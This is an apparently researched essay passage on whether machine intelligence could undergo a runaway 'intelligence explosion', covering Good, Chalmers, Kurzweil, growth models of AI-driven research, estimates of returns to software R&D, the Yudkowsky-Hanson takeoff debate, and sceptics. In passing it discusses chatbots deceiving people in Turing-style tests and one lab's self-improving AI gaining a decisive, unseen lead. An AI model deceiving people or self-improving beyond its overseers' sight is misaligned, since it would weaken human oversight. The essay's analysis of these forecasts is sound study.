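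The short test is more useful for measuring whether a machine can take a person's place in a conversation without anyone noticing. Jones and Bergen expect this ability to affect jobs that involve brief exchanges, and to change friendships and romantic relationships. Temtsin and colleagues say there is still no mature method for assessing how well chatbots deceive people, and suggest that the game could warn of systems suited to fraud or political manipulation. For that purpose, it doesn't matter that ordinary judges are easy to fool, because fraud victims are seldom experts either.

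## Why might machine intelligence suddenly accelerate?

A machine that was good at building better machines might set off runaway progress, whether or not it could pass a Turing test. The argument for this dates from 1965. Its supporters have since spelled out its premises, and economists' models of research give a fairly exact condition under which it would hold.

### The argument in words

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, reasoned roughly like this:

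1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine will therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines will design better ones still, so there will be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess what principles its successors would use.

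The third step follows almost by definition, because a machine that is better at everything is better at design. But the fourth step doesn't, because each new machine might be only slightly better than the last, or take longer to design, and in either case the improvement could peter out.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that machine intelligence would accelerate progress. Natural selection solves problems by letting animals live or die. People can instead imagine what would happen, which Vinge thought let them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. He expected machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds to bring a similar jump. He saw no reason why these machines would not create still more intelligent beings, "on a still-shorter time scale". He expected the change to come faster than any earlier technical revolution,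 and thought it might surprise even the researchers who triggered it.

The analogy supports one large jump better than a series of them. People have had imagination for tens of thousands of years, and for nearly all that time they did not use it to make a smarter species. Vinge himself doubted that speed alone would be enough, and suggested that a dog's mind running very fast might live through a thousand years without a single human insight.

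Vinge also described how the runaway might fail. If brains turned out to be far more powerful than most of his contemporaries believed, or if machines could not think at all, engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex hardware, and computers would stop improving. People would probably see this as a golden age, though it would also be the end of progress.

### The premise that carries the weight

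The philosopher David Chalmers set the argument out more carefully. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for machines at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for machines as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. His premises were:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
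3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion is much less dramatic than Vinge's. All three premises also assume that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their abilities. A nuclear war or a ban on the research could stop them, for example.

For the first premise, Chalmers argued that if the brain is a machine, people should eventually be able to copy it, and that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to as well. For the second, he relied on extendible methods, his term for methods that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having babies isn't extendible, because getting better at conceiving doesn't produce cleverer children. Copying a brain isn't either, because making the copy more exact won't make it more intelligent. Machine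 learning probably is, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

The third premise is Good's fourth step. Chalmers identified the assumption it needs, the "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, then after fifty generations the machines are about 117 times as intelligent as at the start. But if, as Chalmers supposed, a gain of 10% leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, even over infinitely many generations.

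Chalmers considered diminishing returns of this kind one of the most promising objections to his argument. Intelligence might also have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. When he replied to 26 commentaries on the article two years later, he was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the proportionality thesis.

Whether progress looks like a sudden acceleration also depends on how one measures intelligence. A series of improvements that is a runaway on some scales may look like steady progress on a logarithmic one. Chalmers therefore restated the argument without relying on the idea of general intelligence. His version requires an ability, such as programming, that helps its owner create systems with more of that ability, and a link between it and abilities people care about, such as skill at science. This version suits a machine that is superb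 at AI research and poor at much else, but the link is a further assumption. Chalmers found an explosion in the capacity to do science more plausible than one in the capacity to be happy.

Machine intelligence might accelerate without reaching a singularity. *Against the singularity hypothesis* divides the idea into three parts: a quantity, such as the general intelligence of machines; a claim that its growth will accelerate; and a claim that the acceleration will cause a discontinuity in human history. Good's reasoning is mostly about the second part. The size and length of any acceleration would depend on numbers that he didn't have.

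### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. He argued that each generation of tools helps people build the next, so technology improves exponentially, and that when one technology reaches its limits, another replaces it. His best-known example is the computing power a dollar buys, which kept growing as engineers moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

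In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil estimated that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The calculation doubles the rate every decade and, as in his dispute with Kapor, applies the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade, which gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

This calculation does not require an intelligence explosion. The doubling time stays at ten years throughout, and machines that design machines are just the latest tools to continue the trend. Kurzweil could therefore be right about the trend even if Chalmers's proportionality thesis is false.

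In a 1996 article, Yudkowsky extrapolated from the speed of hardware to predict a sudden acceleration. He supposed that computing speed doubled with every two years of research work, and reasoned that machines with human-level ability would double their own speed in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on. Their speed would become infinite after four years. Yudkowsky later labelled the article obsolete. His argument counts the time needed to design chips but not to manufacture them, and factories don't speed up merely because the designers think faster. Chalmers thought that extrapolating hardware speed was a poor way to predict AI because the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms.

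### A model of self-improving software

Software avoids that particular difficulty, because a laboratory can run a better program on the chips it already owns. Economists have a standard equation for how research improves a technology, which Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = *θ* × *A*^(1 − *β*) × *R*^*λ*

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software, or how much useful work it gets out of a given set of chips, and *R* is the research input. The constant *θ* sets the overall speed. A larger *β* means each percentage gain gets harder to find as the software improves. The constant *λ* measures how much extra researchers add. If they often duplicate each other's work, doubling their number less than doubles the progress, and *λ* is below 1.

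Suppose that AI does all the research and that the number of chips is fixed. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers, so *R* is proportional to *A*. The equation then becomes

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

where *k* is another constant. If *λ* is larger than *β*, the percentage growth rate rises as the software improves. If *λ* is smaller, it falls. The ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* is the returns to research, which is how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. Growth accelerates when *r* is greater than 1, and each doubling takes 2^(*β* − *λ*) times as long as the last. This is a numerical form of Chalmers's thesis, with efficiency in place of intelligence.

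If *β* is 1 and the first doubling takes twelve months, ten doublings, which make the software 1,024 times as efficient, take the following times:

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Total for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 3.5 years | 20 years |

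When *r* is above 1, the curve is hyperbolic, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after two years in the top row and 7.7 years in the second. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, calls the accelerating outcome "foom" and the slowing one "fizzle".

Growth changes only gradually as *r* passes 1, though the table might suggest a sharp break there. Ten doublings take 9.4 years if *r* is 1.02 and 10.7 years if it is 0.98. The two cases would look almost the same for a decade, even though the first is heading for infinity.

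The speed also depends on more than *r*. The top row assumes *λ* is 2, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress four times as fast, which is hard to believe. If *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.3, *r* is still 2, but ten doublings take 4.7 years instead of two.

The length of the first doubling matters at least as much. All the times in the table scale with it, and it could be far shorter than a year if the switch to AI researchers suddenly multiplied the amount of research. If the first doubling took one month, ten doublings would take less than six months with *r* at 1.2, and about 20 months with *r* at 0.8. Most people would still call the second case sudden, though it would not be an intelligence explosion because progress would be slowing down from the start.

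### Estimates of *r*

The research institute Epoch AI tried to measure *r* from the history of software in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* The best data came from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test every proposed change and estimate how much each update improves the program's rating. The researchers converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have produced the same improvement, and used the number of tests as the research input.

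They estimated *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is just below the threshold of 1, but if the errors follow a normal distribution, there is about a one in eight chance that *r* exceeds it. Two standard errors either side give a range from 0.53 to 1.13. In the model above, with *β* at 1 and a first doubling that takes a year, ten doublings would take about 65 years at the bottom of that range and seven years at the top.

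For four other kinds of software, the researchers had much less to work with:

- computer vision, which recognises what is in an image;
- reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward;
- SAT solvers, which search for values that make a logical formula true;
- linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints.

Here the researchers knew only the average rate of improvement over several years, and they measured research by counting the people who published on the subject. The median estimate of *r* was above 1 in all four cases, but none of the results was statistically significant. Each was based on a single data point and their initial assumptions, so nobody could check whether the equation fitted the data.

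Some of these estimates also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The model requires an estimate of how efficiently a finished AI system runs, because that determines how many AI researchers a laboratory can run on its chips. The vision data measure how much computing it takes to train a system, and the reinforcement-learning data measure how many examples a system needs. A laboratory could halve the computing it uses for training without being able to run any more AI researchers.

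Epoch AI gives most weight to the chess result. It considers an *r* above 1 very plausible for software in general, but does not see strong evidence that software alone could sustain an explosion. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth of Forethought, who examined the question in 2025, also think *r* could exceed 1. Epoch AI's researchers got a median of only about 0.25 for the whole American economy, so research seems to be unusually productive in software.

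*the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more doubtful about the whole approach. Its estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models also put a lot of probability on values above 1, but it concludes that the data are weak, the models are misspecified, and targeted experiments would be more useful than further estimates. That seems right. The published figures are a good reason to take the possibility of an explosion seriously, but they are poor evidence about whether one would happen.

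### Can thinking replace computing power?

The main objection to the simple model is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. Researchers have to train models to find out which ideas work, and this takes a lot of computing power. If a laboratory suddenly had a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

Epoch AI accepts that the model overstates the case for an explosion if experiments matter and better software doesn't greatly reduce the computing power they need. It also notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates. One possible explanation is that faster chips let researchers try more complex ideas, some of which make software more efficient. If so, software progress might slow once the number of chips stopped growing.

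Suppose, for example, that in one year a laboratory's software becomes 3.5 times as efficient, while its research labour grows 1.6-fold and its computing power fourfold. Efficiency has then doubled 1.8 times and labour 0.68 times, so if labour was responsible for all the progress, *r* is about 2.7, far above the threshold of 1. If labour and computing power contributed equally, *r* for the two together is about 1.35. But AI researchers on fixed chips would add only labour, which is half of the input, so the relevant *r* is about 0.7. The same year's progress therefore implies either an explosion or a slowdown, depending on how one divides the credit between labour and computing power. With these invented figures, labour would need to account for about 64% of the research input for growth to accelerate.

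Those who expect an explosion reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a laboratory can train the same model with half the computing power, it can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. In the example, both inputs would then grow with the software, and *r* would return to 1.35. AI researchers could also choose their experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small models.

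This reply is strong for experiments of a fixed size. It is weaker for research on the largest models, because those models grow as the field advances, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. If researchers need a full-scale training run to settle a question, more reasoning can't replace that run.

There is a further question of how far labour can stand in for experiments when one becomes plentiful and the other does not. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If *σ* is 1 or more, extra labour can keep raising the total research input without limit, even if the number of experiments is fixed. If *σ* is below 1, there is a ceiling. When the two inputs start out equally important, unlimited labour can raise the total to at most 2^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)) times its starting level:

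| Elasticity of substitution, *σ* | Highest possible research input, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 or more | No ceiling |

For workers and machinery in ordinary industry, most estimates are below 1. If AI research is similar, software alone cannot keep progress accelerating forever. But the limit may be too high to matter much. With *λ* at 0.6, a 32-fold increase in research input would at first make progress eight times as fast, a startling change even if it later faded.

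A company could test this directly by giving some of its research teams far less computing power for several months and seeing how much less they discovered. An experiment with far more labour and the same number of chips would be closer to the situation that matters. A company could run it by adding AI systems to existing teams, if the systems were good enough to count as researchers.

### Lasting acceleration or a single jump

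The equation also assumes that AI researchers can keep going indefinitely. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) drops this assumption. It points out that in the standard models, AI either multiplies the work of human researchers or replaces them, and that in both cases better AI permanently speeds up progress.

In the apple-picking model, each new generation of AI agents makes some discoveries on its own and then quickly reaches diminishing returns. Once another dollar spent on agents brings no more progress than another dollar on people, the laboratory goes back to investing in human research. Progress jumps with each new generation, then slows until the next one arrives.

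Suppose each generation of agents finds improvements that would have taken people six months, and a new generation appears every year. The laboratory then makes about 18 months of progress a year, and its pace stays constant. For an explosion, each generation would have to find more improvements than the last or arrive sooner. Both are possible, since better software might speed up the arrival of the next generation. The model is most convincing while agents can find only some of the improvements that people can. If a generation could find all of them, people would have no research to go back to, and the agents' discoveries might be enough to produce the next generation immediately.

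Partial automation can also hide how close a laboratory is to a sharp acceleration. If AI does part of the research instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research is twice as fast when AI does half the work, ten times as fast at 90%, and a hundred times as fast at 99%. Most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks, which are probably the hardest. Someone who saw AI take over 90% of the work might reasonably expect an explosion soon, but automating the remaining 10% might take decades.

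### Software alone, or chips and factories as well

If software alone falls short of the threshold, AI could still speed up the design and production of chips. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops, whose effects add up. Suppose AI systems do all the research on both software and chip design, and each field has its own returns to research. In the simplest version of the model, growth accelerates if the two returns add up to more than 1. If the return for software is 0.83, the chess estimate, the return for chip design would only have to be a little over 0.17.

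Epoch AI likewise thinks a software-only explosion requires considerably stricter conditions than one in which hardware improves too. With hardware involved, however, the explosion would be slower, because each round of improvement would have to wait for new chips and perhaps new factories. The growth model does not include those delays.

A growing supply of chips could also bring very fast progress without an explosion. If AI does all the software research and *r* is 0.8, software efficiency eventually grows four times as fast as computing power. If computing power doubled every year, software efficiency would double every three months. That growth would be exponential, but the doubling time would not get shorter, and growth would slow down if companies stopped buying chips.

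Several published models of AI progress include both software and hardware research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes two, one by Davidson and one by Epoch AI, which split this research into many tasks and estimate how automating them would bring AGI closer. The distinction between the software and hardware loops matters for policy as well as forecasting, because a government could see a chip factory being built and count its machines, but outsiders might not know about a software explosion inside a single company until it was well under way.

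### One laboratory or the whole economy

In a debate held mostly on a shared blog in 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued mainly about whether an intelligence explosion would begin in one place. Yudkowsky thought a single project might get its system to improve itself, then pull so far ahead that nobody could catch up. He pointed to human evolution, in which fairly small changes to ape brains produced a species that could build cities and rockets.

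Hanson doubted that any one insight would matter so much. In his view, intelligence consists of many separate skills and a vast amount of knowledge, and people usually improve complicated technologies through thousands of small innovations. Firms buy these from each other, copy them or hire away the people who know them. Even a very clever machine would do better to trade with the rest of the economy than to invent everything itself. He expected machines to make the whole economy grow far faster, perhaps doubling it within months, but he didn't expect one laboratory to take it over.

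Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he frames it as a question of "cognitive reinvestment," or how much more intelligence a mind gains by using the intelligence it has to improve itself. He considers local and distributed explosions separately and presents the underlying economics as an open problem.

The growth model shows when each side's picture is more plausible. Suppose that two laboratories are identical except that one is three months ahead, and that neither learns from the other. If software efficiency doubles every twelve months, the leader's software is always 1.19 times as efficient as its rival's. If instead *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes twelve months, the leader's advantage grows from unnoticeable to decisive. Its software is 1.25 times as efficient as its rival's after a year, 2 times after 21 months and 4 times after 23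 months, shortly before the formula breaks down.

This outcome depends mostly on the assumption that neither laboratory learns from the other, which Hanson rejected. If the second laboratory could copy each discovery within a month, it would never be more than a month behind. Even a month would be a large gap in the final stage, but by then the leader might have run into a shortage of chips. Yudkowsky's picture therefore requires a high *r*, good secrecy and few bottlenecks, while Hanson's requires only that one of these be missing.

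The speed of a takeoff is a separate issue, although people often discuss the two together. Paul Christiano gave a testable definition of slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore mean growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown for long. His main argument was that before anyone builds an AI system that is extremely good at improving AI, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse at it. That earlier system would already be very useful, and companies would already be using it.

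This is a good argument against an explosion with no warning, but the warning could be short. The slightly worse system might arrive only a few months earlier, too late for companies to reorganise around it. If the last few research tasks hold back the rest, a system that can do 95% of the work may have a modest effect, while one that can do all of it may have an enormous effect. Christiano's prediction also depends on AI spreading through the economy about as fast as it improves. A laboratory that kept its best systems for its own research could go through a fast takeoff in software while world output grew at its usual rate.

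## Why do some hold that no singularity will come this century?

Some people who expect no singularity this century think it is impossible or more than a hundred years away. Others expect AI to transform life gradually, as electricity did, or think machines will match people without runaway growth afterwards. Evidence against one of these views may not count against the rest. For example, a machine that outdid every scientist in 2035 would refute people who thought such machines were centuries away, but not those who expected them to improve at an ordinary pace.

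### Who holds which view

In 2008 IEEE Spectrum asked several prominent scientists and engineers whether a singularity would happen. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, thought it unlikely, "at least for a long time". He pointed to what people can do with their hands and bodies, and admitted he didn't know why he felt as he did. Many forecasts of a singularity rely on Moore's law, his rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, thought a singularity might happen one day but doubted it would in the next couple of centuries. Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer and later turned to brain research, expected machines more intelligent than people but no runaway growth.

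The psychologist Steven Pinker saw "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". He compared it with domed cities and jet-pack commuting, which people could easily picture but never got. The comparison is a fair answer to anyone who argues from imagination alone, but it doesn't address the argument from returns to research.

Few sceptics say that superhuman machines are impossible. The physicist Roger Penrose comes closest, arguing that human mathematical understanding goes beyond anything a computer can calculate. Turing answered a similar objection in 1950 by pointing out that nobody had shown people to be free of the limits that apply to machines. Despite its absolute title, *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, by the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2012), argues mainly that Kurzweil's version will not happen in the twenty-first century.

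More sceptics expect a long wait. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepted that people might have superintelligent AI in a century, but thought this less likely than many of his readers did. When IEEE Spectrum put similar questions to a new group in 2017, one expert expected computers to match the brain by 2029, while another thought it would take "maybe many hundred years" (Crowder, 2017).

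The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known defenders of gradual change. Hawkins, the AI researcher Toby Walsh and the philosopher David Thorstad doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen.

### Do all exponentials turn into S-curves?

Modis argues that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply quickly until they run short of grass, and their numbers then level off along a logistic curve, or S-curve. He thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the early parts of such curves for exponentials.

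A little algebra shows how slowly the two separate. In the logistic formula *x* = *K* / (1 + *a*e^(−*kt*)), *K* is the ceiling. The matching exponential, which the curve follows at the start, is (*K*/*a*)e^(*kt*). Dividing the first by the second gives 1 − *x*/*K*, so the logistic curve falls below the exponential by exactly the share of the ceiling it has reached. This is how the gap grows for a quantity that at first doubles every year:

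| Share of the ceiling reached | Gap below the exponential | Growth still to come | Time until half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,000-fold | 10 years |
| 1% | 1% | 100-fold | 6.6 years |
| 10% | 10% | 10-fold | 3.2 years |
| 50% | 50% | 2-fold | – |

Modis measures the gap relative to the logistic curve instead of the exponential, so he gets 11.1% at a tenth of the ceiling. He thinks most people would recognise a gap of 15%, which appears at about 13% of the ceiling. The gap is harder to see in real data, because anyone fitting an exponential will choose the one that keeps the gap smallest. In one of Modis's examples, the total amount of oil produced in the United States, an exponential fitted as well as an S-curve until 1951, when the total had reached about 20% of the ceiling he estimated.

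Neither Kurzweil nor a sceptic can use a good exponential fit to show whether growth will continue or soon stop. Kurzweil accepts that his exponentials will eventually level off, but he expects this to happen so long after the singularity that it won't matter. The two sides therefore disagree about how high growth will go before it levels off, and early data are little help in estimating that.

Modis has an argument about the height too. He claims that a growth process has little effect on society until it reaches about a tenth of its ceiling, just as rabbits can still eat a small seedling. If computing is already changing society, it should therefore have at most about ten to fourteen times as far to grow. This is a rule of thumb drawn from a few examples, and the later record of his S-curves is mixed:

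- **AIDS:** From data up to 1988, he forecast that the disease's share of deaths in the United States would level off at 2.3%. It did so by about 1995, well below what many people had feared.
- **Transistors:** In 2012 he expected at most another eightfold increase in the number on a microprocessor. Intel's Poulson chip of that year has 3.1 billion, which would put the limit near 25 billion. Apple's M1 Max of 2021 has 57 billion, though it includes graphics circuits that Poulson lacks.
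- **The Internet:** He thought that use had reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72% of the population, and that outside America and the European Union it would rise only to 33% within ten years. By 2024 more than nine in ten Americans and about two-thirds of the world's people were online. He had allowed for a second wave of growth after a lull.

His ceilings also depend heavily on which years he fits. His S-curve for world population since 1900 has a ceiling of about nine billion people. For the past two thousand years, he gives a ceiling of 1,750 billion, but he also says the population had reached 23% of the ceiling by 2000, which would put the ceiling at about 26 billion.

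Kurzweil's main reply is his law of accelerating returns, which holds that successive technologies turn many small S-curves into one long exponential. Annual American oil output, for example, fell for most of the four decades after 1970, as expected from an S-curve, until fracking raised it to record levels. Modis answers that the small curves form part of a larger S-curve. He may be right, but the disagreement is then about the ceiling of the larger curve, which is even harder to estimate.

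Sceptics can point to a similar trend that failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to the growth of the world's population that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. As *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* notes, the population left this curve in the mid-1960s, and it is now a little over eight billion. People who expect a singularity can reply that population growth slowed because parents chose to have fewer children, whereas a company can copy an AI system as often as its chips allow. The example still shows that a hyperbolic trend can fit centuries of data and then fail within a decade.

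### Kurzweil's chart of milestones

Kurzweil's best-known chart lists turning points from the origin of life to the personal computer. It plots how long ago each happened against the time until the next, on logarithmic axes. The points lie near a straight line, which he takes as evidence that change has been accelerating for billions of years.

The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil had picked many of the early events arbitrarily. Kurzweil answered with a version that combined 15 lists by other people and followed the same line. But Modis had collected those lists for his own research, and he says only 12 of the 15 were independent. One had arrived without dates, so he added them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. He calls some of the others weak, including one that a biology professor had posted online as a class assignment.

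Even twelve independent lists could share a bias, because people remember recent events better than distant ones. Suppose a historian lists five events from the past ten years, five from the ninety years before that and five from the nine hundred years before that. The average gap between events shrinks about tenfold with each step toward the present, and the trend seems to reach a singularity in the historian's lifetime. A historian in 1500 who chose events the same way would have got the same result. The writer Kevin Kelly made this criticism in 2006, when he showed that a chart of such events always places the singularity near the present.

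Modis had a similar worry. Someone told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) replies that people won't forget the greatest events, and that his results depend mainly on the period since the Renaissance, which is too recent for much forgetting.

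That is a reasonable answer about memory, but his method may create some of the acceleration in another way. He sorted 128 events into periods that lengthen by a constant factor going back in time, then treated each cluster of events as one milestone. The gaps between milestones therefore tend to follow the same pattern. Sceptics who reject Kurzweil's chart on these grounds should be equally wary of Modis's conclusions.

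### The missing milestones

Modis used his milestones to predict when the next ones would come. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. He assumed that all his milestones were equally important, so the change each one brings is one divided by the time until the next. He fitted an exponential curve and a bell-shaped curve (the growth rate of a logistic curve) to 27 of these values. Both fitted about equally well, except that the exponential was too high for the latest value.

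The exponential version forecast the next five milestones for 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the logistic version forecast the next one for 2033 and the one after that for 2078. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) reports that none of the five milestones forecast by the exponential version had appeared, and concludes that change is near its peak.

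However, the missing milestones are poor evidence against Kurzweil. Modis's curve is exponential in the number of the milestone, not in calendar time. The gaps between milestones are about 14, 6.5, 3.1, 1.5 and 0.7 years, each less than half the one before, so the curve predicts an unlimited number of milestones by about 2022. Measured in calendar time, this growth is hyperbolic. The curve's failure rules out a singularity in about 2022, but Kurzweil's date is 2045, and Modis admitted in 2012 that the method could be wrong by more than twenty years.

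In 2025 Modis added AI, which he dates to 2023, as a milestone comparable to the Internet, which he dates to 1995. The gap was 28 years, compared with 14 under the exponential forecast and 38 under the logistic one. The logistic forecast was closer, but it was still ten years late. The date for AI is also open to argument. If it were 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, the milestone would come only three years after the exponential forecast.

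The gaps between the six latest milestones in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, so change has not slowed down by Modis's own measure. The peak is an extrapolation, because he places it between the Internet and AI, after the last of the 13 values he used. The fitted curve matches those values very closely, but it has three adjustable constants, and only about five of the values are large enough to affect the result much. Modis expects the next milestone in about 2050. He calls the method approximate and leaves open whether the acceleration will continue.

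### Allen's complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued against a near singularity in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 article in MIT Technology Review. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, their argument is that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware, and that researchers could get this software in three ways: by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating one, or building something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045, on this argument, would require a massive acceleration in neuroscience.

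Allen and Greaves expected what they called the "complexity brake" to slow progress. Understanding the brain's structure, they wrote, "is getting harder as we learn more" (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011), because each discovery reveals further differences between the brain's parts that need explaining. They thought a singularity was possible but would be "a very long time coming" (quoted in the reading list *Existential risk from AI*).

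Kurzweil replied in the same magazine within days. As in his dispute with Kapor, he argued that the genome holds too little information to describe a very complicated design. He concluded that the brain's trillions of connections must come largely from repeated patterns. He also denied that software improves slowly. Over 15 years, computers had become 43 million times faster at solving one planning problem, about 1,000-fold through better hardware and 43,000-fold through better algorithms.

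The point about the genome is weaker than it looks, since a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand. Other supporters of a singularity questioned whether anyone had to understand the brain. Cannon (2011) argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that scanning lets people model systems they do not understand.

Language models support Cannon's view of the need for understanding, though not of the value of scanning. Their builders took Allen's third route and trained networks from scratch, so the slow progress of neuroscience did not hold them back. But a more general form of the complexity brake is still plausible. It corresponds to a large *β* in the growth model, which slows progress even when nobody tries to copy a brain.

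### Would smarter machines run into limits?

Hawkins granted that computers might one day design faster computers, but he argued that there are limits to how large and fast a computer can be, so "we'd just get there a bit faster". However, an intelligence explosion requires only that these limits be far above human ability.

The physical limit on energy use, at least, seems distant. At room temperature, a conventional computer must use at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules to erase one bit. Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for a 16-bit operation. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, the chip would use more than 200,000 times the minimum. Engineers may never get close to that minimum with silicon, but better software could let the same chips do more.

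Hawkins also argued that intelligence comes largely from experience, so a machine, like a person, would need time to train in each field. But a company can train one system and copy it thousands of times, while every human student has to start from the beginning. His argument still applies to knowledge that nobody has yet, because a machine may have to wait for slow experiments to get it.

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the writer Ramez Naam accepts that machines may improve themselves, but calculates how each improvement could be smaller than the last. He supposes that the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of that intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor about 40% more intelligent than itself (√2 is 1.41). That successor could manage an improvement of only 19%, and all the later gains together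 would only double the first AI's intelligence.

In Naam's model, an AI exactly as intelligent as its builders could make no improvement, however long it worked. But human researchers have improved AI enormously since the 1950s without becoming much more intelligent themselves. The model leaves out time and the knowledge that researchers accumulate. In the growth model, difficulty that rises too quickly makes each doubling take longer, but it doesn't limit the total.

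Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, collected several objections in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He thinks machines may well surpass people, but he doubts that runaway self-improvement will follow. He sees no reason why human-level intelligence should be the tipping point. He also distinguishes the ability to do a task from the ability to get better at doing tasks, so a brilliant machine might be unable to improve itself.

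The usual reply is that the tipping point comes when machines can do AI research without waiting for people, because companies can then add researchers as fast as they can add chips or improve the software. Human intelligence has no special role in this account. AI research is a task like any other, so a machine could in principle learn it. Walsh's distinction is still a useful warning against predicting a machine's ability to do research from its success at chess or conversation.

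Walsh also argues that some problems are too hard for any increase in speed to help much. A program that has to try every combination of *n* yes-or-no choices needs 2ⁿ steps, so a computer a million times faster can handle only 20 more choices in the same time. But engineers rarely need to try every combination. Good programs often find useful answers to very large problems of this kind, and human researchers make discoveries without solving such problems perfectly.

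In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that the hypothesis is an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, and that its supporters have not provided it. One of his reasons is that computing power has grown exponentially while performance at tasks such as chess and Go has improved only at a roughly steady rate. If a thousand times as much computing power brings only a modest gain, intelligence might not grow explosively even if computing power does.

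Whether the gain seems modest depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 50 points a year improves steadily in rating, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold every eight years. Neither scale measures research ability, which is what matters for an explosion. Thorstad's demand for evidence is fair, but it also applies to confident sceptics, who are forecasting the next seventy years or more.

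### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on how inventions spread. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in April 2025, they distinguish improving AI methods from building useful products and from adopting those products. Each step has its own delays. Factory owners needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Hospitals, courts and banks have another reason to move slowly, since mistakes there can ruin lives. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

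They count electricity and the Internet as "normal" technologies, so they are not predicting that AI will be unimportant. That September, they explained in a guide to the essay that a normal technology need not be mundane or predictable.

The strongest objection is that an AI company can use a new system in its own research the day training ends, without waiting for hospitals to adopt it, so a fast takeoff could still begin inside one laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI developers also depend on the outside world, because they learn what their systems get wrong when people use them for real work. How much they depend on it is uncertain. Developers can check programs and mathematical proofs fairly easily inside a laboratory, but testing whether a system gives good medical or business advice is much harder there.

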